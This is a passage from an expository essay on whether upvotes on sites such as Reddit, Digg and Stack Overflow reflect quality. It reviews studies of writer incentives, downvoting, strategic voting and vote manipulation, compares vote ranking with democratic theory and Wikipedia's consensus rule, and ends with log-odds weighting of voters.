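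They asked how well criteria that people can put into words explain each kind of judgement. They trained one language model on how well each text met a list of criteria, such as whether a story's rhythm holds up when read aloud, and another on the text itself, so that it could learn whatever the judges were responding to. For upvotes on stories in the subreddit r/WritingPrompts, the criteria model ranked a well-liked story above a less-liked one about 66.5 per cent of the time, and the text model did so 79.2 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent, so the criteria accounted for about 57 per cent of the text model's improvement over guessing (16.5 of 29.2 points). For stories that experts had put on best-of lists, the criteria accounted for all of the improvement.

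Across the fields, criteria explained expert picks best and community votes worst, and they explained less when more people took part in each decision. Crowds may still judge well, since two people who looked at texts that the criteria had underrated found that many were clearly written, original or had a twist at the end, which are real merits but hard to define. The results suggest that readers upvote for different reasons than experts give, and that a site can't reproduce its readers' votes by writing down what a good post looks like.

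Citations and prizes, two respected verdicts on research papers, can favor different qualities. Spangher and colleagues ranked criteria by how well each predicted that a paper would be highly cited, and again by how well each predicted that it would win a prize. The agreement between the two rankings was only 0.47, where 1 would mean the same order. That figure compares criteria, not papers, so it doesn't show how often highly cited papers win prizes. They count citations as community votes, which is debatable because the voters are themselves researchers, so the disagreement is within a single profession. Part of it may come from exposure, since a paper that more people read has more chances of being cited.

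In mathematics, correctness was a poor predictor of which answer was accepted. On the question-and-answer site Mathematics Stack Exchange, the person who asked a question can mark one reply as accepted. Programs that checked for correct formulas and similar features picked the accepted answer over another at most 55 per cent of the time. Criteria about the argument, such as brevity and the absence of gaps, identified it 65 to 66 per cent of the time. This is probably because many rejected answers were also correct, and because programs can only crudely check a proof written in ordinary language. When most replies are right, votes mainly reward the clearest one, which is useful to readers, but the same preference for clarity can put a wrong reply on top, as with the wing.

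Criteria accounted for about 85 per cent of what the text could predict about upvotes on r/Jokes, although the researchers had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to explain. The strongest criteria were whether people would want to share the joke and whether it misled the listener before revealing the truth.

Votes suit jokes, which only have to amuse. Plays are similar, and the crowd's choices held up well. Code comes next because readers can run it before voting, though the Stack Overflow evidence concerns the answerers' experience, not whether their answers worked. It is harder to tell whether votes track quality for forum essays, since the only later verdict comes from the members who awarded the karma. Scores deserve the least trust when voters cannot observe a product's main merit, such as the safety of a car seat. For those products, choosing by the higher star rating was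 only slightly better than tossing a coin.

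## How do people behave once votes decide what is seen?

Studies that compare votes with expert opinion or test results treat the posts as fixed. On a real site, writers know that votes decide how many people read them, so they may put in more work, less work or a different kind of work. Voters know this too, and some vote to move a post up or down the page, whatever they think of it.

### Writing for attention

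In 2011 Arpita Ghosh and Preston McAfee modelled a site as a game between writers, and Ghosh's survey *Social Computing and User-generated Content* (2012) summarises the model. Each potential writer decides whether to post and how good to make the post. A better post takes more effort, and the reward is exposure. Ghosh and McAfee looked for an equilibrium, where no writer could do better by changing their own decision, to predict how many posts a site will get and how good they will be.

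Suppose a forum gets 1,000 post views a day. A careless post takes little effort, so it is worth writing if it gets at least 10 views. A careful post takes more effort and is worth writing only if it gets at least 200. If the site shows posts in random order, each post gets an equal share of the views. People then write careless posts until there are a hundred of them, with 10 views each. A careful post would also get about 10 views, so nobody writes one. Ghosh describes this outcome as a flood of low-quality contributions.

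Now suppose votes always put careful posts above careless ones, and that first place gets 500 views, second place 250, and so on, halving each time. Four careful writers get an average of 234 views each, which is enough to make the effort worthwhile. A fifth would lower the average to 194, which is too low, so only four people write carefully. Six careless posts share the remaining 60 or so views. The site now has ten posts, four of them careful, instead of a hundred careless ones. If the site had 10,000 views a day, split in the same proportions, there would be 49 careful posts, and a careless one below them would get almost no views.

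Ghosh and Hummel (2014) proved in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Rank-Order Mechanisms for User-Generated Content* that when posts are ranked by votes, even the worst post written in equilibrium approaches the best possible quality as the available attention grows without limit. Ranking by votes also leads people to write better posts than sharing attention in proportion to each post's upvotes does.

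The prediction is less favorable when the reward is limited. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (Zhu, Xie and Cheung, 2025) gives an example with three writers, in which the best two posts each earn half of a total reward of 1.

- If a perfect post costs 0.25, all three writers produce one.
- If it costs 0.4, each writer produces a perfect post about 77 per cent of the time, and otherwise one of at most half that quality.
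- If it costs 1, nobody goes beyond half of perfect quality, and the average is a third.

If more and more writers shared the same reward, each could expect so little of it that average quality would fall towards zero. Zhu and colleagues show that many ranking rules prevent this, because existing writers compete so hard that a newcomer can't expect to profit.

In *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026), readers choose whether to seek out good items or take whatever they are shown. In this model, a site where nobody writes carefully and nobody reads selectively is always stable, because no writer or reader gains anything by changing alone.

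In these models, "quality" means roughly the chance that a reader who sees a post will respond well to it, which is equal-exposure preference. If most readers upvote the familiar but wrong account of how a wing produces lift, the models predict that writers will compete to write the most attractive version of that account. Ghosh lists other simplifications: quality has only one dimension, all readers value the same things, writers decide without seeing one another's posts, and voters don't vote strategically.

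### Subreddits that hid their scores

If the models are right, weakening the link between votes and attention should bring more posts and less effort. Since 2013, Reddit has let moderators hide the scores of new comments for up to a day, although readers can still sort the comments by score. *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit* (Tausczik and Cupani, 2020) compared 34 programming and data science subreddits that used this setting with 34 similar ones that didn't, over five and a half months.

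| | Scores visible | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that got at least one reply | 71% | 80% |
| Poor replies per post | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Replies with links per post | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Blocks of code per post | 0.24 | 0.14 |

The last three rows cover only posts that got a reply. Hiding scores was associated with more poor replies and, if a link is a sign of usefulness, more useful replies. But it was also associated with about 40 per cent less code, which takes the most thought to write. This fits the idea that visible scores make people hesitate to join in but reward effort.

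But the differences look large for such a mild change. Half of these subreddits hid scores for an hour or less, and about half of all comments arrive after the first hour. The subreddits may have differed in ways that the matching missed. Those that hid scores originally had about twice as many moderators as the rest, and Tausczik and Cupani counted a reply as poor if moderators had deleted it or its score was 0 or less. Any remaining difference in moderation would therefore look like a difference in quality. Tausczik and Cupani don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

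### What downvoted writers do next

In *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014) found that downvotes did not lead people to write better or post less. They studied 42 million comments and 140 million votes from the news sites CNN and Breitbart, the games site IGN and the Korean entertainment site Allkpop.

People who get downvotes were probably writing worse comments to begin with, so Cheng and colleagues trained a program to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its words alone. They paired authors with similar histories whose comments had the same predicted share, but readers had received one comment well and the other badly. Then they compared each author's next three comments.

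Authors who were downvoted wrote worse comments afterwards, as judged from the text, while upvoted authors' next comments were no better. Downvoted authors posted 30 per cent more often than before, upvoted authors 20 per cent more often, and those who got no feedback 15 per cent less often. Downvoted authors also downvoted others more in the following week, which could spread the effect.

The program is the weak point because its predictions explained only a quarter of the variation in the quality ratings people gave a sample of comments. The share of upvotes explained just 12 per cent. Readers may have downvoted a comment for a sneer that the program missed, and someone in a sneering mood would have gone on to write more bad comments even without the downvotes. Cheng and colleagues reply that the decline also appeared in other threads, so arguments within one thread can't be the whole explanation.

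A more recent study supports the finding that downvoted users post more, but not that their posts get worse. Dolan (2026) reports in *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?* that Varad Deolankar, Jessica Fong and S. Sriram followed 17,525 Reddit users for 61 days. They relied on the fact that a fall in karma from 101 to 99 looks worse than one from 102 to 100, although both are two points. Users whose loss was more noticeable posted more, apparently until their karma recovered, and didn't abandon the subreddits where it had happened. When a strongly worded comment fell below zero, its author tended to use milder language the next time they mentioned the subject.

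A writer may soften a claim because it was exaggerated or because it was unpopular, and the score is the same signal in both cases, so milder language isn't necessarily a sign of better argument. The University of Michigan's *Tuning the tension* reports that the researchers asked whether a forum where everybody drifts towards moderate opinions is also an echo chamber.

### The wording that earns upvotes

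If writers adjust to votes, it matters which habits votes reward. In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026) studied 11 million posts from 100 subreddits in 2020. They compared posts in the top quarter of their subreddit by score with posts in the bottom half, controlling for the author's record, the subreddit and the time of posting.

Posts that invited a broad discussion had 43 per cent higher odds of a high score than narrow requests for help, and clearly written posts had 40 per cent higher odds. Posts made up largely of questions had 30 per cent lower odds. These figures are for a difference of one standard deviation in each trait. If a post would otherwise have a 25 per cent chance of a high score, inviting discussion or writing more clearly would raise it to about 32 per cent, and relying on questions would lower it to 19 per cent. Insulting language reduced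 the odds by about 5 per cent, and tentative language also reduced them to some extent.

Rewarding clarity and civility is good for almost any forum. The penalty for tentative language is more troubling. On a subject like back pain, the honest answer is often that a remedy might help some people, but a writer who says it works has the advantage. The preference for discussion over requests for help also favours posts that many people can answer, as with community posts on the EA Forum.

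Goyal and colleagues point out that a score shows approval but doesn't guarantee accuracy. Their estimates depend on having controlled for everything that affects both wording and votes, which nobody can check. They did not test whether writers change their style to win votes, but they cite Gurjar and colleagues, who found that people whose post suddenly went viral posted more often afterwards and made their later posts more like the viral one.

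### Work that nobody would write without readers

The argument for letting votes decide what is seen is that most contributors are unpaid, and attention is what a site can offer them. *Feedback loops of attention in peer production* (2009) found that attention helps keep the most prolific contributors active, who produce most of the content on many sites.

Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan (2024), in *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?*, compared Reddit users who had just had a highly upvoted post, or one with a paid award, with similar users who hadn't. The rewarded users posted 2 per cent more often per day, their later posts scored 57 per cent higher, and moderators removed 2 per cent fewer of them per day. The researchers treat the higher scores as higher quality, but the scores could equally have risen because the users had learned what the subreddit's readers like, or because readers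 recognised their names. The fall in removals is better evidence of improvement because it doesn't depend on votes, but it is small.

In an experiment, Srinivasan (2023) used automated accounts to add comments to randomly chosen Reddit posts, and the extra attention led people to produce more content. A little attention had a large effect, but the effect of additional attention shrank quickly.

If that is right, a site would get more work by giving many writers a little attention than by giving a few writers a lot. Ranking by votes tends to concentrate attention on a few. Srinivasan argues that a platform can gain from showing some poor content, because the attention encourages producers and increases the supply of good content. Ghosh and Hummel's model favours steep rankings because its main risk is that careless posts will be rewarded, whereas the risk in Srinivasan's is that good writers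 will give up. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that this second risk is real, since people who got no feedback were the most likely to leave.

Some people would write good answers whatever the reward. *Implementing Optimal Outcomes in Social Computing* (2012) allows for heavily invested users who always do so on topics they care about. Votes are more likely to encourage tedious work, such as writing tested code. They do little to encourage a careful answer to a question that only ten people will ever read, however useful it is to them.

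### Voting to get a result

Voters can sometimes get a better result by not voting for their favourite post. Suppose seven readers choose a post of the week with one vote each, and the older post wins a tie. Three vote for A, the oldest, and three for B. Priya likes C best, then B, then A. If she votes for C, A and B tie and A wins. If she votes for B, it wins by 4 to 3, which she prefers.

Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the incentive to vote strategically. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that any rule for picking one winner will sometimes reward a voter for submitting a false ranking. The proof applies when at least three options can win, no single voter decides the result, and chance plays no part. Gibbard's version covers every kind of ballot, and shows that under any such rule some voter will have no ballot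 that is best regardless of how the others vote.

Approval ballots avoid this in the special case where a voter likes some options, dislikes the rest, and has no preferences within either group. In 1978 the political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Peter Fishburn showed that honest voting is always best for such a voter. An upvote can only help the post that receives it, so she has no reason to withhold one from a post she likes or give one to a post she dislikes.

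Most readers have finer opinions than an upvote can express. Suppose a reader would rate A at 9, B at 6 and C at 2. She should upvote A and not C, but whether she should upvote B depends on which of the others it is competing with for first place. If it is competing with C, her vote helps. If it is competing with A, her vote could put B ahead of her favourite. In a secret ballot she would have to guess which contest was close. On a site that displays the totals, she can see that A has 40 points, B has 39 and C has 5, and withhold her vote from B. If C were ahead of B an hour later, she would upvote B, even though her opinion had not changed.

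When people can see the total, they can also vote to move it towards the score they think a post deserves. Suppose 60 per cent of readers think a joke deserves 10 points, 40 per cent think it deserves 30, and all of them vote only for this reason. Everyone upvotes the joke until it reaches 10. Above that, the larger group downvotes it and the smaller group upvotes it, so the score hovers around 12 whether 100 or 10,000 people vote. The score therefore no longer measures how many people like the joke, even though all of these voters do.

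The studies of Amazon reviews and of artificially downvoted news comments suggest that some readers vote this way. Their corrections were probably fair, because most of these voters had nothing to gain. But Ghosh notes that people often rate contributions that compete with their own, and on a page of answers, downvoting a rival's answer has the same effect on the order as upvoting one's own.

### Voting rings and bought votes

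One person's vote rarely changes a page with thousands of voters, but a new post has very few voters. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) estimates that 0.25 per cent of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view. At that rate, two or three of the first 1,000 people to see a post would vote, and five friends could outvote them. Since a single early vote can raise a post's final score, the friends' votes may also lead other people to upvote it.

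For *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow*, Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues (2021) read 1,697 posts in which the site's users discussed cheating. They identified six kinds. The most common was the voting ring, whose members upvote one another's questions and answers. In one example, students at a single university apparently created dozens of accounts, answered their own poor questions with largely plagiarised text and upvoted the results. Another kind was revenge voting, in which someone downvotes a person's posts in retaliation.

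Mazloomzadeh and colleagues wrote two programs to find such users. One looked for small groups who mostly answered one another, too quickly for outsiders to join in. The other looked for sudden jumps in reputation. Stack Overflow had already taken reputation away from 60 to 80 per cent of the users these programs flagged. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues believe the rest are cheats whom the site missed, but they may be honest users who were wrongly flagged. These percentages don't show how common cheating is.

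Outsiders can do the same thing with fake accounts. According to Vice's *Researchers Apologize for Gaming Reddit with Fake Accounts*, the consulting firm Thinkst easily sent posts to the top of r/netsec, a computer security subreddit with about 130,000 subscribers. Moderators there spotted only 20 of its 50 accounts. In r/worldnews, with more than 6 million subscribers, the firm had less success promoting posts but could still bury them, pushing one from 70 points down to 30. Thinkst advised starting early, before ordinary readers could upvote.

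People buy votes often enough to support a trade. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) linked 18,617 software projects and about 301,000 accounts to suspected campaigns of fake stars. The Next Web (2017) describes how Hack PR, a public relations firm, spent $255 on Reddit upvotes to promote a campaign and reported 6 million website hits. But the firm had a commercial reason to credit its own tactics, and more than 50 news outlets had covered the story within days, so the upvotes can't account for all of the traffic.

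## Does the comparison with democracy justify ranking by votes?

Buying upvotes seems scandalous only if readers' honest votes should decide what everyone sees. Many people think they should, because ranking by votes seems democratic. The comparison with democracy combines several arguments: that many people judge better than a few, that everyone deserves an equal say, and that editors have too much power. One of these arguments could apply to a site even if the others don't.

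### Founders, users and researchers

Kevin Rose started Digg in 2004 because Slashdot, an older technology news site that he liked, didn't show its readers all the stories that others had submitted. Digg's users could see every submission and endorse, or "digg", the ones they liked, and the most popular stories went to the homepage. In Business 2.0's profile *How Digg.com is democratizing the news* (2006), Rose called this "a democratic approach to news", with no "handful of editors in a smoke-filled back room". In Mother Jones' *In Digg Nation* (2007), he compared Digg to a newspaper whose front page "the masses" chose.

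*Hatred Of/And Democracy* (Smith, 2018) cites Reddit's former slogan, "today's headlines, chosen by you, not editors", as an example of the site presenting itself in democratic terms. In Amanpour and Company's *CEO of Reddit Believes the Platform Can Heal America's Divides* (2025), co-founder Steve Huffman still described it this way, recalling that he had wanted a place "controlled by users, run by users". Asked how Reddit chose what to show without an algorithm, he replied that it was "all through the voting", although Reddit has also announced that machine learning will personalise its home page.

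Users took the comparison with democracy seriously. In May 2007 Digg removed items that disclosed how to get around the copy protection on HD-DVD discs. Users revolted, and Rose sided with them despite the risk of a lawsuit that could have destroyed the company. In August 2009 Reddit's administrators deleted a link that exploited a flaw in the website of Sears, a department store, after Sears asked them to. More than half of the links on Reddit's front page that day were about the deletion. Mills took this as a sign that many users thought the community alone should choose the prominent links, though others defended the administrators.

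Stoddard found the same idea in the wider claim that likes, shares and votes on social media create a "digital democracy of content". He tested whether this democracy works by checking whether popular articles were good. That test is reasonable only if the purpose of a democracy is to make good decisions, which political theorists dispute.

### Many heads

The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends democracy for the quality of its decisions. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that a large, varied group tends to be wiser than a small group of clever people, because its members notice different things and the clever few may share a blind spot. Members pool what they know in discussion, then settle the matter by majority vote. Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann, in *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018), rest much of their case on the jury theorem and its later refinements.

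The argument seems to suit a site with thousands of voters. Together they know more than any editor, and if one of them corrects a false statistic, others can vote the correction to the top of the comments. In his doctoral thesis, *Distributed Moderation systems*, Mills (2013) compares Reddit to eighteenth-century coffee houses, where, according to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, citizens formed public opinion by arguing with one another. On Reddit anyone can propose a topic, voters choose which topics to discuss, and thousands of people can join a single discussion.

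In Landemore's account, though, people discuss the question before they vote on it. On a feed, many people vote first, often without opening the post, as Glenski and colleagues found on Reddit. Suppose a post with a misleading chart gets 200 upvotes in its first hour, and then a commenter exposes the mistake. Most later readers understand the correction and give the post 100 downvotes against 50 upvotes, but it still has 150 points. Mills thought such sites might amplify what most of their users already believed, without much deliberation.

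The voters must also be answering the same question, and it must have a right answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate this with Britain's 2016 referendum on the European Union. Whether people *prefer* to remain is a question about their preferences, while whether membership is *better for the UK* may have a correct answer. The question on the ballot was whether the country *should* remain, which people can interpret either way. An upvote button comes with no question, so adding up the votes doesn't pool readers' knowledge of anything in particular.

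Someone who values democracy only for its decisions would have a reason to give it up if voting regularly produced bad ones. Calling a ranking by votes democratic therefore adds nothing to the evidence about how often votes identify better posts.

### An equal say

Other theorists think voting is fair even when it gives a poor result. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from the fact that people need to act together although they disagree about what to do. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he argues that majority voting respects them all because it gives each person's view the most weight possible without giving anyone else's less. Thomas Christiano adds in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that everyone's judgement leans towards their own interests, so nobody can reasonably insist that theirs should prevail. He argues that an equal vote lets people see that their society treats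 them as equals.

A front page raises a similar problem. It has room for perhaps 25 posts, readers disagree about which ones belong there, and no reader has a special right to decide. Giving each account one vote on each post seems fair, whether or not the chosen posts are good.

Votes that count equally in a post's total can have very unequal effects on its rank. Because of the logarithm in Reddit's 2014 formula, each of a post's first ten upvotes had, on average, nine times the effect of each of the next 90. A defender can reply that everyone has an equal opportunity to vote early in the queue of new posts, but the *GuessTheKarma* questionnaire showed that few people take it.

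Waldron's argument also depends on people needing to make one decision together. A town that can afford only one bridge has to decide where to build it. But a website can easily show different pages to different people, so lovers of owl photographs and students of tax law don't have to outvote each other. Subreddits already separate such groups to some extent.

The argument is stronger where many people look at the same page. In *Researching Social News*, Mills followed posts in three subreddits in December 2010. They received an average of 5.3 votes a minute while on the front page, 0.44 while on the main page of their own subreddit and 0.02 while on none of the pages he tracked. He suggested that the front page gave users a shared idea of what was on Reddit and what the site stood for. Choosing the posts for such a page affects everyone who uses it. As a site personalises its pages, voters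 have less of a common decision to make.

Even on a shared page, equality may not mean sorting by total votes. Christiano thinks majority rule has less authority over a minority that is outvoted nearly every time. People who lose on one issue in a legislature may win on another with different allies, but a minority with its own tastes can lose every place on a vote-sorted page, every day. In that case, concern for equality is a reason to give the minority a share of the places.

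The philosopher David Estlund raises a more basic difficulty for theories that rely on fairness alone. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he points out that tossing a coin is also fair, since it favours nobody. Most people would rather vote, which suggests that they expect voting to produce better decisions. The equivalent of a coin toss on a website is a random order, which gives every post the same chance and every reader the same influence. Few readers would want a front page sorted that way. Anyone who prefers one sorted by votes is assuming that votes carry some information about which posts are worth reading, so the fairness argument has to be combined with the argument about many heads.

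### A ranking binds nobody

An election or referendum settles a question for everyone, including those who lost. In the UK's 2016 referendum, 48 per cent of voters chose to remain in the European Union, and they had to leave too. Because so much is at stake, democracies keep a register of voters and a secret ballot, give people time to hear both sides, and protect some rights that no majority can take away by an ordinary vote.

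A feed has none of these protections by default, but it can manage without some of them because the stakes are lower. Readers who are outvoted on Reddit can still read the losing post, and Reddit has a "controversial" page for posts with similar numbers of upvotes and downvotes. They can also stop following a subreddit, start their own or leave the site. Many people evidently did leave Digg. Reddit overtook it in 2010, and Digg sold for $500,000 in 2012, five years after it was valued at more than $60 million.

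A vote-sorted page needs less justification than a government because nobody has a duty to read the top post or believe it, whereas the losers of an election generally have a duty to obey the new law. For the same reason, a post's score has less authority than an election result.

The freedom to leave is less useful to writers than to readers. Anyone can create a subreddit, but Mills counted thousands with only one or two subscribers. A writer whose posts always lose the vote on a big site can publish elsewhere, but he can't take the audience with him.

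### Having the right to decide

Even if a community is entitled to choose its own front page, it doesn't follow that the posts it chooses are good. Estlund identifies the opposite mistake, of thinking that people who know better are entitled to rule, and answers the would-be ruler: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know what a patient should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to make him eat it.

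A decision can also have authority when it is wrong. If a jury follows the proper procedure and convicts an innocent woman, the prison has the authority to hold her until a court overturns the verdict. Estlund uses the jury to explain this. Its authority comes from a procedure that people can reasonably accept and that tends to do better than chance, so it doesn't disappear each time the jury makes a mistake.

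The same holds for a popular but wrong explanation of how a wing produces lift. Knowing the correct explanation doesn't give an engineer the right to delete the wrong one from somebody else's forum, and 1,800 net upvotes don't make the wrong one true. "The community chose this" is a good answer to someone who asks why a post is on the front page, but not to someone who asks whether it is true.

A community can also use its votes for a purpose unrelated to quality. On 14 April 2011, two posts in Reddit's politics subreddit asked members to stop linking to the television channel Fox News, because even critical links sent it visitors and advertising money. Members voted both posts to the top. Mills compared the 27 days before with the 16 days after and found that links to Fox were 61 per cent less likely to end with a positive score. There were only 159 such links in all, and other events may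 have played a part. Mills thought it remarkable that an ordinary member could propose a policy and a huge group would apparently adopt it within a day. This was impressive as self-government, but from then on a low score on a link to Fox might show only that voters were observing a boycott, however good the article was.

### Mill and Tocqueville on majority opinion

The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville supported democracy but worried about what majorities do to opinion. He toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, and in *Democracy in America* (1835 and 1840) he described a country where the law left writers free but the majority set limits on what they could safely say. A writer who went beyond those limits lost his friends, his prospects and his public. Tocqueville also thought that equality made people trust the crowd. Someone who regards his neighbours as no wiser than himself won't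 defer to any one of them, but he may suppose that when many equally able people agree, they are probably right. Visible scores may appeal to the same instinct, and the experiments on herding show that many people follow earlier votes.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave several reasons for hearing unpopular opinions. They may be true, or contain a part of the truth that the popular view leaves out. Even when they are false, people who never have to answer them forget the grounds for their own beliefs. A page sorted by score puts such opinions where the fewest people will see them. In *Researching Social News*, the Reddit researcher Mills calculates that if 60 per cent of users held one view and downvoted the other whenever they met it, they could keep it out of every prominent place. If everyone upvoted their own side and downvoted the other, every 100 voters would add 20 points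 to a majority post and take 20 from a minority one.

A defender may reply that sorting comments doesn't silence anyone. The downvoted comment is still there, nobody has a right to other people's attention, and something has to be at the bottom of the page. This fairly answers a complaint on behalf of the writer, but J. S. Mill was at least as concerned about the readers, who lose the chance to find out that they are mistaken.

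Mills tested the fear on the controversy over WikiLeaks' release of American diplomatic cables in late 2010. Among the text posts that users wrote about WikiLeaks in the politics subreddit, 37 per cent were favourable and 19 per cent unfavourable, a ratio of about two to one. Among front-page posts about the organisation, 58 per cent were favourable and 10 per cent unfavourable, or about six to one. Only one of the text posts that reached the front page went against the majority, a long and well-written piece on the harm to diplomacy.

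Mills concluded that voting had pushed minority views to the margins without excluding them. The comparison is rough, since most front-page posts were links and the people who write posts only partly overlap with those who vote. He suggested that users might be following the request on Reddit's etiquette page not to downvote opinions merely because they disagree. That request is a weaker protection than a constitutional right.

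On a site where few people vote, a minority can also skew the ranking. Mills cites reports that a small, well-organised group, the "Digg Patriots", had been burying liberal stories on Digg. An interviewer who noticed how many of Digg's election stories concerned the minor candidate Ron Paul asked Rose whether this was the wisdom of the crowd or the "tyranny of the minority".

J. S. Mill's remedy was proportional representation and extra votes for educated people. The extra votes put him closer to forums that give high-karma members stronger votes than to forums that give each account one vote.

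### Why Wikipedia doesn't decide by vote

Wikipedia lets almost anyone take part but doesn't settle disputes by counting votes. Its consensus policy says that a decision doesn't have to be unanimous, but it is not "the result of a vote". An edit stands if nobody objects. If somebody does, editors talk it over on the article's discussion page and look for a version that meets the legitimate objections. They may hold a poll to see where people stand, but Wikipedia's straw polls page says that the result isn't binding, that "Wikipedia is not a democracy", and that editors still have to address the objections of the people who lost.

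The difference matters most when a few people know something that the rest don't. If 90 people upvote a post and 10 downvote it because its main source is a forgery, the post scores 80, and the score doesn't show why the 10 objected. On Wikipedia, the 10 would have to explain their objection, and if they were right, their argument ought to prevail over the other 90.

The slogan goes back to statements by leading Wikipedians in January 2005, including "It's an encyclopedia, not an experiment in democracy". The quotation comes from *WikiProject Democracy/Development*, a page by editors who oppose the rule and call it "a very unlucky rant". The reasoning behind the rule is still easy to follow, since an encyclopedia exists to inform its readers, and a vote among the people who happen to be editing an article shows what those editors want.

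Consensus has its own failures. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, now calls the original idea "foolishly idealistic". He argues that some disagreements never end, that some people won't give others a fair hearing, and that the word "consensus" has come to mean its opposite. According to a generally friendly account in Mises Daily, Wikipedia's arbitration committee works very slowly and some administrators use their powers to protect partisan versions of articles.

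Discussion also takes far more time than voting. In March 2009 users of a single subreddit submitted 150,042 posts, almost 5,000 a day, and cast 516,775 votes on them, an average of fewer than four per post. They could never have debated each one. A Wikipedia article may last for years, so a week's argument over a paragraph can be worth the trouble, but a news link is out of date by the next day. Wikipedia shows that an open site can use a method other than voting when accuracy matters most, though discussion suits lasting pages better than news.

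### Real editors and real moderators

A defender of voting can say that all these comparisons hold voting to an ideal, when the real alternative is an editor, who also makes mistakes. The journalist Andrew Keen attacked vote-sorted sites in *The Cult of the Amateur* (2007). He called Reddit "a mirror of our most banal interests" and argued that people need professional gatekeepers to tell them what is credible and important. Mills replies in his thesis that Keen never acknowledges gatekeepers' power, or that commercial pressures might distort their choices. Newspaper owners have interests that can bias a paper, and the bias can show in the stories it ignores as well as in its opinion pages. Reddit's voters don't depend on the site's owners for their income, so they have no such reason to avoid a subject.

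Votes also give a chance to things that no editor would have considered. One Reddit user's post about a game of *Civilization II*, a computer strategy game, that he had been playing for ten years reached the front page, and several news organisations then covered it. Editors and voters may give similar amounts of attention to a major news story. Mills found that Reddit's front page carried 249 posts about WikiLeaks or its spokesman during his study, while four leading newspapers published 270 articles between them, and the numbers rose and fell together.

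The evidence on whether voters or experts choose better varies by subject. The crowd did about as well as experts at choosing plays to fund, and much worse than a laboratory would at judging car seats. Rose himself said that Digg's crowd was "really amazing" on Linux, whereas a visitor to the celebrity gossip section might think it was garbage. So editors' mistakes are a good reason to compare editors with voters case by case, but they aren't evidence that voters make fewer.

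The claim that votes take power away from a few people is also only partly true. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Keen cites, 30 users submitted a third of the front-page stories the newspaper observed on Digg. Cybercultural's *Digg and the Power Laws of Silicon Valley in 2006* reports that 119 of the 120 stories Rose submitted reached the homepage. A submitter is more like a candidate than a ruler, because others still have to vote for the story. But Digg showed people what their friends had dugg, so a well-connected submitter started with supporters.

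Digg also decided how to count the votes. At first any story with 15 diggs reached the homepage. Later a story needed support from a varied group of users, under a formula that Rose called the site's "secret sauce". Secrecy makes cheating harder, but voters would not accept an election with secret counting rules.

Moderators, the volunteers who run each subreddit, can remove a post however many votes it has. *The Federalists of the Internet?* defends this arrangement by analogy with federal government, arguing that people who know a community make better decisions about it than a central office applying the same rules to everyone. A rule can also protect a community from the results of its own votes. Reddit's science forum bans jokes, which might otherwise rise to the top, and many members may prefer the ban to the page their votes would produce. Democracies do something similar when they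 put certain rules in a constitution.

Citizens, however, usually have some say in who governs them. Qatar Tribune's *Can democracy work on the internet?* reports that some subreddits hold open referendums on their rules, but that older moderators generally choose new moderators, making the system look like a "benevolent, self-perpetuating oligarchy". Smith compares it to a hereditary monarchy. His example is r/canada, where a moderator said in leaked messages from 2018 that he was becoming a white nationalist. Many users reported that moderators deleted rude replies to racist comments but left the comments up. Smith thinks that voting doesn't help either, since people downvote whatever they disagree with on political subjects. He would give users a direct part in running the forums. The r/canada example can't show that this would work, but it does show that votes on posts can do little about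 a bad moderator.

The defenders are right that readers of a vote-sorted site have more say than readers of a newspaper, who choose neither the stories nor the editor. But they usually have a say only in the order of the posts, not in the ranking formula, the moderators or the owners. In 2023, for example, moderators closed many subreddits in protest at Reddit's new charges for outside developers who used its data. Huffman compared the moderators to a "landed gentry" who pass their positions on to their descendants, and said "that is not democratic". According to Platformer's *What we’re learning from the Reddit blackout*, he was considering letting users vote out moderators more easily, which would not have given them a vote on the charges. In The Daily Beast's *Reddit CEO Slams Protesting Users as ‘Landed Gentry’*, he describes his solution as "more democracy".

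## Which changes to the voting rules bring scores closer to quality?

To bring scores closer to quality, a site has to change how much each vote counts, what question voters answer, what they see before voting, or how the software combines the votes. Letting Reddit's users vote out their moderators would not change what a score measures. Reformers have proposed all four kinds of change, but each proposal addresses only one fault in scores, and several make another fault worse.

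### Giving better judges more weight

A score counts every upvote alike, though some voters judge better than others. If a site knew every voter's competence, and voters erred independently, it could work out the best weights. A voter who is right with probability p should get the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

and the side with the larger total weight should win. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this log-odds rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who published it in 1982.

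The rule follows from how much evidence a vote provides. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time is nine times as likely to vote for an answer if it is correct as if it is wrong, so her vote multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 9. The vote of someone who is right 60 per cent of the time multiplies them by only 1.5. Five such voters together multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or 7.6, so she outweighs all five if they vote against her, but six would outweigh her, because 1.5⁶ is 11.4. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives her a weight of 2.20 and each of them a weight of 0.41. Someone who only guesses has a weight of 0, and someone who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so his vote counts for the other side.

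Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give an example with two voters who are right 90 per cent of the time and three who are right 60 per cent of the time. Counting all votes equally gives the right answer 87.7 per cent of the time, less often than either expert alone. Weighting each vote by the log-odds that the voter is right raises this to 92.7 per cent. With these weights, the two experts decide the result when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

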